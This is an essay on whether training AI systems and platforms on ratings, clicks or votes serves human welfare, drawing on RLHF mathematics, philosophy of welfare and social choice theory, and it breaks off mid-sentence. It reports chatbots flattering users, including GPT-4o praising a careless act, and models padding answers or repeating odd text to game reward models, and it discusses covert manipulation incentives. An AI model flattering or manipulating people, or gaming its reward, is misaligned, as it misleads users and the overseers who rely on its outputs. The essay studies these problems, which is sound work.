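# Whether optimising measured human approval or votes serves human welfare

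## What is measured, what is optimised and what welfare means

Many systems collect signs of what people like and supply more of whatever earned them. Chatbot developers train their models on thumbs-up ratings and choices between two answers, video platforms rank by clicks and watch time, and elections award office by votes. An approval signal is any recorded sign that a person likes or chooses something, and a participant is anyone whose approval, choice or vote a system records and optimises. The usual argument for such systems is that people know better than engineers or officials what is good for them, so giving them what they choose should leave them better off. It often does, but this is doubtful when a person approves of one thing and would be better served by another.

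In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people in the United States each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done, and the other disapproved. People who got the endorsing version rated its answers about 9 per cent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right (by about 25 per cent) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by about 10 per cent). A developer who chose between the two versions on ratings or expected return visits would have released the endorsing one.

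The experiment does not quite prove that the flattering chatbot served these people worse. Some of them may have been in the right, and the researchers measured intentions just after the chat, not what later happened to the friendships. The experiment also had no neutral adviser between the two extremes. But ordinary chatbots readily offer the kind of agreement that people rewarded. The news site The Decoder reported an exchange from the same research in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, where it would affect later visitors who had no part in rating the answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, praised the person's intention to clean up. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

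### The signals in use

A rating, such as a thumbs up or down or a score out of five, records what a reader thought of one answer when they read it. It does not capture what happens after the reader acts on the answer, or what people who did not rate it thought. Two people who like an answer equally may also give it different scores.

Pairwise choices avoid that last problem, since the labeller only has to say which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, reports that some developers let labellers mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight steps, but then discard the strength and train only on which answer was preferred. The preferred answer may still be wrong if the other was worse. Labellers are often paid workers following long written instructions, and it is an open question whether their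 choices reflect their own taste or the instructions. Their preferences may also shift as they label more examples.

Clicks, shares and viewing time are easy to collect in enormous quantities. They record what people did, often quickly. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behaviour will learn them best. The argument is theoretical and draws on earlier experiments. It identifies a real gap, because clicks don't record reflective preferences, which are what people would want after informed and unhurried thought.

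Return visits can reflect a more settled judgement, because someone who regretted the last visit can stay away. But people also return out of habit or compulsion, and an adviser who solves a problem for good gives the client no reason to return. A vote records a choice from a list that somebody else drew up. An ordinary ballot doesn't record the voter's reasons, how much they care, or how they would rank the other options. Unlike someone giving a thumbs-up, a voter is choosing for everybody and will rarely change the result.

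### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

A platform can rank videos directly by clicks, but nobody can rate every answer a chatbot might give. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer. RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to answer questions instead of continuing a text, and it has three steps.

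The developer first collects comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method later developers followed. Each ranking gives six pairwise comparisons for four answers, rising to thirty-six for nine.

The developer then fits a preference model, also known as a reward model: a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, which is much older than chatbots, connects these numbers to choices. If two answers $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a judge prefers $i$ is

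$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being the labeller's choice. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labeller's choice, which is 0.13 if the chosen answer led by two points and 2.13 if it trailed by two.

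Two features of the formula matter for welfare. It uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The comparisons can therefore show that labellers prefer one answer to another, but not that either did the reader any good. The formula also gives each answer one score for everybody. If labellers pick one answer over another 60 per cent of the time, the fitted gap is about 0.4, whether a large minority detests the preferred answer or every labeller is nearly indifferent and wavers.

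In the last step the language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model it started as, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

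The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It averages, over the new model's answers, the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the new model than under the old one, so it grows quickly when the new model favours answers the old one would hardly ever have written. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalised. Without such a penalty, training can push the model towards answers unlike any the labellers saw, where the preference model's scores are little better than guesses. Lambert mentions models that learned to repeat rare scraps of text because these happened to score well.

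Developers have extended this recipe considerably since 2022. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model revises its own answers in line with written principles, and a model replaces the human labeller in choosing which of two answers better fits a principle. For open-ended tasks, many developers now have a model write a list of criteria for each prompt and grade answers against it. Where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics, they reward correct answers without needing anyone's approval. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while model comparisons are consistent but systematically biased. Developers still use human data. Even where they don't, someone has to choose the principles, and the judging model has usually been trained partly on human approval, so the question of whether approval tracks welfare still applies, though less directly.

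### What approval is supposed to stand in for

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers have three main accounts of it. According to hedonism, welfare is pleasure and the absence of suffering. According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or what they would want if well informed. In objective-list theories, certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and health, make a life better even for someone who does not care for them. Only desire theories define welfare in terms of preferences, and philosophers have long disputed whether that is right.

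The accounts may well agree about the quarrel. Losing a friend means less pleasure over the years, a frustrated wish to keep the friend, and one friendship fewer. They disagree about someone who is contentedly and permanently mistaken about having been in the right, since a hedonist need not think that person badly off. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, do not choose a theory. They draw on Aristotle's view of the good life as virtuous activity and Martha Nussbaum's emphasis on achieving human potential, and adopt a working definition based on whether a conversation helps a person's life over days, weeks or longer. Less regret, progress towards goals and better relationships would count as evidence that it does. Passing discomfort would not count against it, which they illustrate with a woman in labour who is in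 great pain and extremely happy. The definition is somewhat vague, but researchers can measure parts of what it covers, and this is plainly different from what a thumbs-up records.

An approval signal is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the quantity that matters. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, best known in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is a later, blunter version of an observation by the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control.

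The length of a chatbot's answers illustrates how this happens. Among answers that nobody has tuned to please, longer ones may well be more thorough, so labellers can reasonably favour them. Once a model is trained to raise its score, it learns to pad its answers, because padding is rewarded as much as thoroughness and is easier to produce. Length then no longer indicates thoroughness. Typically the proxy and the target rise together at first, and then the target falls. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model gets better at winning approval on new prompts as well as old. The pattern is not strictly a law, because a proxy close enough to its target can withstand a lot of optimisation. How close it must be is a mathematical question.

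### When influence is manipulation

A system might also earn approval by manipulating the person who gives it, which is more serious than wasting their time with a padded answer. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, typically covertly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the competing definitions by how they use four elements.

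A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would raise its training reward. One can test for this by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path runs from the system's actions, through the person's beliefs or moods, to the reward. The system may never learn to act on the incentive, so having one does not by itself amount to manipulation.

*Intent* separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about consciousness. One possible check is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts to keep influencing the person. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, so it is hard to base a rule on it. But a rule that left it out would count a system's chance mistakes as manipulation.

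*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where people know of the influence and go along with it, and from coercion, where they know of it and have no acceptable alternative. Covert influence doesn't require falsehood. For example, someone can keep a friend off a plane by telling true stories of recent crashes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on warning users about such tactics, bases its whole definition on covertness, describing covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

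*Harm* is the most contested of the four elements. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by exploiting inertia, but it is not obvious that anyone is worse off. To call an influence harmful, one has to say how the person would have fared without it, and there may be no good answer for someone who has used a recommendation feed for years. Dropping the element is also a problem, because some systems are useful and are designed to change people's beliefs, such as a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more.

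The endorsing chatbot in the quarrel experiment meets some of these tests. Flattery raised its ratings, so training on those ratings would create an incentive to flatter. Cheng and colleagues report that people often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so its influence was at least partly covert. Harm is plausible. Intent is missing, because the researchers set the chatbot up to flatter. The chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it offered agreement, flattery or validation that the facts did not warrant. Whether sycophancy is also manipulation depends on how much weight one puts on intent.

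### Three ways for approval to fail

Complaints about optimising approval tend to run together three failures that have different causes.

The signal can be a poor measure of what a person wants. Someone might watch videos until two in the morning and wish the next day that they had gone to bed, but the platform has recorded several hours of approval. A labeller might approve a wrong answer because it sounds authoritative, which Carroll and colleagues suggest may be one reason chatbots so often sound confident. This kind of error can occur with only one person, even if what that person wants never changes.

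Accurate individual signals can also be combined badly. If two people each gain a little from an option and a third loses a great deal, a majority vote selects the option even though it lowers average welfare. Combination also fails when participants can see one another's choices. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman recounts, listeners chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. Songs with an early lead attracted more downloads, so a few songs took most of the downloads and a song's popularity varied widely across otherwise identical settings. A song's quality, as judged in a control condition, was a poor guide to its success, even though each listener may have downloaded a song they liked.

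Lastly, the system can change the person to raise the signal. A feed optimised for total viewing over months can score higher by making its users easier to keep watching. The signal may then be perfectly accurate, because these users now want what they are getting. How far a system's training encourages this depends on the period over which its reward is counted. In standard RLHF, the prompts come from a fixed set and the model's answer does not affect the next prompt. The model can therefore gain by swaying a labeller's view of that answer, but it is not rewarded for changing the labeller's tastes over time. Training on long conversations, or on whether users return, removes that limit. Repeated retraining on data from the same users may loosen it too, even if each round optimises only short-term approval.

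With a single answer, misreporting is hard to distinguish from changing the person, since a labeller taken in by a confident tone has given a false report and has also been briefly changed. Over longer periods the distinction matters because the remedies differ. Asking people for their verdict a week later, when they have had time to think, may well correct a misreport. It won't fix a bad rule for combining verdicts, and if the system has changed what people want, the later verdict will reflect that change.

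## Whether getting what one prefers is good for one

A defender of approval signals can admit that clicks and ratings measure preferences only roughly and still say that people should get what they choose. They might argue that people judge their own good better than anyone who might overrule them. They might also argue that a person's life going well simply consists in their getting what they want. This second claim, which is about welfare itself rather than who knows best, is much stronger and has drawn most of the philosophical objections.

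### The case for leaving people to choose

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic statement of the claim about knowledge. Mill held that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders can, and that society should restrain adults only to prevent harm to others. It may punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but nobody simply for being drunk. He acknowledged that some adults govern themselves no better than children, and that long experience has shown that gambling and drink make people miserable. He answered that society has the whole of childhood in which to teach prudence, and that coercion makes spirited people rebel. His main argument is that when the public interferes in private conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". He thought a majority can judge fairly well what harms its own members, but that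 its view of how somebody else should live is at best some people's opinion of what is good for others, and often only their distaste. His examples include Puritans who suppressed music and the theatre.

This argument assumes only that people choose better for themselves than their would-be guardians would, not that they choose well. It is harder to apply to a feed than to a law, because a feed has to put something first. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems shape preferences, concludes that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral. Designers can't just leave users alone, but Mill's warning still applies to designers who think they know what users ought to watch.

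The economist Robert Sugden makes a related argument against behavioural paternalism, the view that governments or firms should use psychology to steer people away from their own mistakes. Its advocates usually say they are only helping people get what they would choose if they were free of bias. Sugden, writing with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux in 2016, objected that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose settled preferences would appear once the errors were removed. Psychologists have found no such agent. If someone takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, there may be no fact about which they really prefer. Sugden would judge institutions by the opportunities they give people, whatever those people turn out to want. That is a good reason to offer choices, but a weaker reason to let an algorithm choose for people based on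 their past clicks.

The desire theory of welfare is the view that getting what one prefers is good for one. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, reports that early welfare economists thought welfare was a state of mind and used preferences to measure it, while later ones took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences. John Harsanyi called this "preference autonomy", the principle that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants. The best-known argument for the theory comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, who held that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that will never appeal to her. The theory can also explain why friendship and knowledge look like goods for everybody, since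 nearly everybody wants them.

On the standard version of the desire theory, a desire is fulfilled when the thing wanted happens, whatever the person feels. A false memory of the summit does not fulfil someone's desire to have climbed Everest, and a chatbot's mistaken assurance does not fulfil someone's desire to have been in the right in a quarrel. So even someone who thinks welfare consists entirely in fulfilled desires has no reason to equate it with a thumbs-up.

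### Wants that do not seem to benefit anyone

The simplest objection to the theory that getting what one wants is good for one is that people want things because they are misinformed. Heathwood imagines wanting a slice of cherry pie without knowing that one has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He replies, without changing the theory, that eating the pie is good in itself, but the allergic reaction frustrates many other desires, such as not to feel sick or to go on a hike, so the person is worse off on balance. This seems right as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't make measured approval a better guide to welfare, because a café that counts orders records the desire for pie and none of the desires that eating it frustrates.

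A harder objection concerns people who have learned to want little. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, illustrated this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet seem to have felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see it as a wrong. If welfare is getting what one wants, lowering deprived people's expectations would apparently improve their lives. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue similarly that unequal power has shaped people's preferences about work, care, risk and obedience.

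A desire theorist can reply that the women surely wanted to be strong and healthy and wanted their children to live, so many of their desires went unmet even though they did not complain. The more thoroughly people have adapted, the less convincing this reply is. But adaptation doesn't always distort desires. A pianist who loses the use of a hand and comes to love teaching has also adapted, and nobody would call the new desire false. Elster's test was whether people had deliberately shaped their own desires or the desires had changed without their noticing. One should also be wary of discounting the wishes of the oppressed, since that takes another decision away from people who already get to make few. The objection does establish that contentment is weak evidence of welfare among people who have known nothing better. For example, a pupil who has only had bad teachers may give a mediocre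 tutor full marks.

Some desires are hardly about the person's own life. In Derek Parfit's example, you meet a stranger who has what may be a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. Years later he does, but you never hear of him again. It is difficult to see how his recovery improves your life. The usual reply is to count only desires about one's own life, but the line is hard to draw, because a parent's wish for a child to flourish is about somebody else and still seems to be part of the parent's welfare. Approval data also mixes these two kinds of desire. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, while also thinking that, all things considered, it should not write them. Someone who votes to raise their own taxes is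 presumably making this all-things-considered kind of judgement, so it would be a mistake to read the vote as a report of self-interest.

Another of Parfit's cases bears directly on systems built to be used often. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) cites it against the view that more satisfied desires always make a better life. Suppose someone offers you an addictive drug, with a lifetime supply. The drug gives no pleasure, but you would wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose. You would satisfy a very strong desire every day, yet few people would accept the offer. Desire theorists usually respond that desires about one's life as a whole take priority, and you would rather not live the addict's life, however many desires it satisfied. The same response covers the smoker who wants to give up but lights another cigarette. This response is reasonable,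 but it separates welfare from most of the choices people make in the moment, which are the choices a shop's till or a video feed records.

### Counting only what an informed person would want

Many desire theorists prefer to revise the theory so that it counts only the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. Richard Brandt proposed a kind of therapy in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind. He considered the desires that survive this process rational. This resolves the cherry pie case, since someone who vividly appreciated the allergy would probably no longer want the pie.

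Defining a person's good by their informed preferences creates a new difficulty, which James Griffin illustrated with caviar. A fully educated Griffin might love caviar, but the actual Griffin doesn't, so giving him some now would not benefit him. Railton avoids this by asking what the informed person would want for his actual, uninformed self. The informed Griffin, as an adviser, can then recommend something other than caviar. But he might also despise his ignorant counterpart and wish him ill. One can stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for the person advised, but then the definition is circular, because it explains what is good for someone by appeal to an adviser who already aims at it.

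Information also may not change people's preferences as much as the repair requires. John Rawls imagined a gifted man whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in parks and on lawns. He might know everything about the alternatives and still go on counting. A desire theorist can accept that this is a good life for him. Anyone who insists that a properly informed person would stop has probably assumed that counting grass is worthless, and so has moved to an objective-list theory.

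Anybody building a system also faces the problem that idealised preferences cannot be observed. They have to be inferred from what people do, together with some theory of how people go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that behaviour alone, even with a bias towards simpler explanations, is not enough to distinguish a person who pursues their aims imperfectly from one who systematically works against them. The inference needs assumptions about which choices are mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sensibly suggest giving more weight to choices that followed longer deliberation, but this is still an assumption.

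Whoever supplies those assumptions has some authority over the user, so the objection from paternalism returns. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper that favours AI designed for human flourishing, asks when a system may resist what a user says they want for the sake of their longer-term good, and whether users, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define that good, but leaves both questions open. Anderson and colleagues, who want language models optimised for well-being, answer the objection with consent. Users would choose how much a chatbot challenges them, see brief reasons when it does, and be able to switch the challenge off. Anderson and colleagues concede that this does not remove all paternalism. It does meet much of Mill's complaint, because the user sets the standard and can revoke it. The choice of setting is itself a preference and may be ill-informed, but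 a user is better placed to make it calmly and in advance than while being flattered.

*Constructive Alignment* notes that bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. A doctor who applies this distinction asks whether a patient is able to decide, and can respect the patient's decision even if the doctor thinks it foolish.

### Preferences as evidence

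In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute well-being. Preferences may still be good evidence of well-being, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. If they are, economists can keep using choices to assess welfare without first settling which theory of welfare is correct.

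Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three conditions for treating people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what benefits them, and be choosing for their own benefit. Suppose someone who meets all three conditions picks A over B. She is choosing for her own benefit, so she must have judged that A would be better for her. Because she is a competent judge and her beliefs about the options are true, that judgement is correct.

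The inference from preference to welfare fails if any one of the conditions is missing. Hersch gives the example of a drink laced with arsenic. Someone might drink it because she doesn't know about the arsenic. Someone in a fragile state might drink it because she wrongly judges that death would be good for her. And someone might drink it with full knowledge and sound judgement to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned. Weakness of will also violates the last condition, as when a smoker knows what would be better for her and smokes anyway.

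The conditions explain why approval is more reliable in some cases than in others. A shopper choosing between two familiar loaves probably meets them all. A patient who gives a high rating to a confident but wrong medical answer has false beliefs about what she is rating. In the quarrel experiment from the previous section, many people also misjudged what they had been given, calling the flattering chatbot objective. In practice the conditions hold to a degree, which makes Mill's comparison relevant. If people pick the better of two options 70 per cent of the time and an expert picking for them would manage 60, their choices deserve more trust than the expert's, although they are often wrong. For medical answers, the expert may well choose better.

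But to tell whether someone is a competent judge, one needs some idea of what is good for people, and Hausman was trying to do without a theory of that. He relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it. On Hersch's charitable reading, platitudes show in which kinds of situation people choose well, and one can then trust their choices in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as choosing between cotton and polyester school uniforms. Hersch objects that the same reasoning equally supports other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction or statistics on health and literacy. When these disagree with people's choices, Hausman's account gives no reason to favour the choices. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) adds that somebody still has to show that self-interested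 preferences are reliable enough, or are the best evidence available.

Both criticisms seem correct, and they matter more to an economist who wants to rely on choices alone than to a developer who can collect several kinds of data. The developer can treat clicks, ratings and later surveys as evidence of differing reliability, and can use the three conditions to decide what to look into when two of these sources disagree.

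### When more use means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose users choose against their own plans. The paper starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. The platform's operators are in the host's position, because they want only to make the user happy but can see only how long each session lasts.

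The user has a reflective self, which weighs up the future, and an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. While the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average. Each item also uses up time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item the reflective self stays interested with probability $q$. Separately, each item has a probability $p$, called the content's moreishness, of hooking the impulsive self. When that happens, the user goes on to the next item without deciding anything, so the reflective self can leave only when an item fails to hook.

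A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and the user gains $\bar v - W$ from each. After that the user has had enough, but stays for as long as items keep hooking, which is $p/(1-p)$ further items on average, at a cost of $W$ each. Writing $S$ for the reflective self's utility and $T$ for the length of the session,

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

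If the first expression is negative, the reflective self foresees a bad bargain and never opens the app, so both quantities are zero. Greater moreishness thus lowers utility and lengthens the session by the same mechanism. With $W = 1$, $\bar v = 3$ and $q = 0.5$, the formulas give these averages:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Utility to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
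| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Operators who maximise session length will settle on a moreishness of 0.8, where the user gets nothing from the platform. This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If only moreishness varies, sessions lengthen until the user is on the point of leaving the platform, so the longest sessions are worth exactly zero to the user. Operators see engagement rise steadily, and then a heavy user suddenly deletes the account.

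The operators could also have lengthened sessions from two items to three by making content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. Raising $q$ to two-thirds with no moreishness does this and increases utility to 6. Making the content moreish instead ($p = 0.5$) gives the same average session length but a utility of 3, so the operators can't tell the two changes apart by average session length.

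Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since what appeals to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose the value of an item in the example rises with moreishness, as $\bar v = 3 + 2p$. As $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, session length increases and utility rises from 4 to 5. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at a $p$ of about 0.88, when sessions last nine or ten items. An operator who saw early surveys and usage data rise together could easily conclude that usage was a safe target.

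Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must be more moreish, or take longer to satisfy the user while being worth less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They also show that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If, in the example, no item has more than a 10 per cent chance of hooking the user and every item's value is within 0.1 of 3, a user whose best session is two items long loses at most about 0.74 in utility, out of about 4, by getting the most engaging content instead of the best.

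In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a decision to visit is better evidence of benefit than the length of the visit. This ranking fits Hausman's conditions, but treating even a visit as evidence of benefit assumes that the user can forecast fairly accurately how the session will go. A user who always expects to watch two videos and watches twelve could keep coming back to something that leaves them worse off. The model also holds tastes fixed, so it does not cover systems that change what their users want.

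Its main philosophical assumption is that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Sugden would object to this, with some reason. People's plans can be too high-minded, and an evening of silly videos may do someone more good than the educational lecture they had meant to watch. But a weaker assumption is enough for the argument. If the reflective self's verdict is merely better evidence of welfare than the impulsive self's next click, maximising session length is still a mistake wherever content is very moreish.

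### Standards in place of preferences

IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, observes that most AI systems deployed at scale still rest on the assumption that if they match people's preferences, they will also match their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption is wrong even for a single user with no bad habits.

They argue that a preference ranks two options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. People construct their preferences from values such as honesty, health or beauty, and one can't tell what a person would endorse in a new situation without knowing which values shaped the preference. People also can't always put their values on one scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy in severe poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither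 option and still not consider them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher income abroad would settle the choice, and for her it would not. A preference model can't represent this, and it gives both options the same score if people in her position split evenly. Preferences also change over time. Counting informed preferences can accommodate changes that come from learning. But other changes come from drift, deliberate commitment, or an oppressive or addictive environment, and in those cases the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones.

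Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant would help someone facing a hard choice to understand it, without pretending to know the answer. It would put a person's values ahead of a passing request, and might try to talk an angry person out of hurting someone. They accept that learning a reward from preferences is adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another. They also point out that developers already do something similar to what they recommend, since labellers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than whether they like it.

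A defender of preferences can reply that appealing to agreed standards only moves the problem, because people's agreement on the standards is another recorded sign of what they approve of. Mill's warning about majorities applies fully to that agreement when the standards concern how other people should live. The defender can add that people have preferences about whole courses of life and about what sort of assistant to have, so "a good assistant" may just be the one they would prefer on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves grant that a utility function over entire histories can express much that a simple reward cannot.

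Much of the theoretical disagreement may therefore be about what to call a preference. The practical advice still holds despite the reply, because people give different answers to different questions. Someone who has just quarrelled with a friend may like the flattering answer better, but pick the other one if asked which was fairer to the friend. The same person might well support a general rule against flattery if asked when they had no quarrel in mind.

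## What votes and comparisons reveal about average welfare

Elections and chatbot developers have to turn many people's choices into one result. That result can serve the group badly even if every participant judges their own interest correctly. How likely this is depends on why people disagree.

### When everyone has the same interest

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analysed the most favourable case for voting in 1785. A group has to choose between two options, one of which is better for all its members. Each member has the same probability $p$ of recognising the better option, judges independently of the others, and votes for whichever option seems better. If the number of voters $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

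$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Condorcet's jury theorem applies when a group votes between two options and each member independently has the same chance of picking the better one. If that chance is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. When each member is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time in a group of 101, and 99.9 per cent of the time in a group of 1,001. So voters don't have to judge their interests perfectly, as long as there are many of them and each judges independently and slightly better than chance.

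The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. If $p$ is 0.45, larger groups do worse, and a majority of 101 people is right only 16 per cent of the time. Independence matters as much. If the 101 people follow five commentators in roughly equal numbers, the group has in effect five voters, and its majority is right 59 per cent of the time when $p = 0.55$. Voters who judge a government from the same news reports are not fully independent either.

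The most doubtful assumption for approval signals is that one option is better for everybody. Standard RLHF makes a similar assumption. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it treats conflicting labels as noisy observations of a single truth. That is reasonable when labellers disagree about whether a sum is correct, but much less so when some want blunt advice and others want gentle advice. The theorem doesn't apply when interests differ in this way.

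### A majority with little at stake

Suppose a hundred people must share one of two options, A or B. Each person assigns each option a utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good it is for them. Sixty people value A at 0.55 and B at 0.45, while the other forty value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the vote by 60 to 40, but average utility is $0.6 \times 0.55 = 0.33$ under A and $0.6 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.67$ under B, so the group gets about half the average utility it would have had under B. Average welfare is only meaningful if one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss, which some economists deny.

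Ballots don't record how much voters care, and noisier choices can do better. Suppose each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\beta(u_A-u_B)$ in place of the gap between two answers' scores, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are that person's own utilities. The temperature parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably choices follow utility. (It is unrelated to the weight on the drift penalty in RLHF, for which the same letter is customary.) The formula gives these results for the hundred people:

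| $\beta$ | The sixty pick A | The forty pick A | A's share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 38% |
| 16 | 83% | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% |

At $\beta = 5$, the sixty waver because they have little at stake, so their choices partly cancel out, while the forty nearly always pick B. B therefore wins most comparisons, as it should. At $\beta = 50$, hardly anyone wavers, and the comparisons produce the same winner as the ballot. The noise in people's choices reflects how much they care, and that information is lost when their choices are nearly certain.

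This only works if people waver more when less is at stake. But a tired labeller wavers about everything, and a labeller may consistently reject answers over spelling mistakes they care little about.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a concept from voting theory. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. Writing $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of utilities in a population and $n$ for the number of people who supply comparisons, the distortion of a method $f$ is

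$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\mathcal{D}}\; \limsup_{n \to \infty}\; \frac{\max_x \mathrm{AvgUtil}(x)}{\mathrm{AvgUtil}_n(f)}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the utility it could have had. When a model has to stay close to its starting point, the best achievable utility is the highest among models that stay equally close.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

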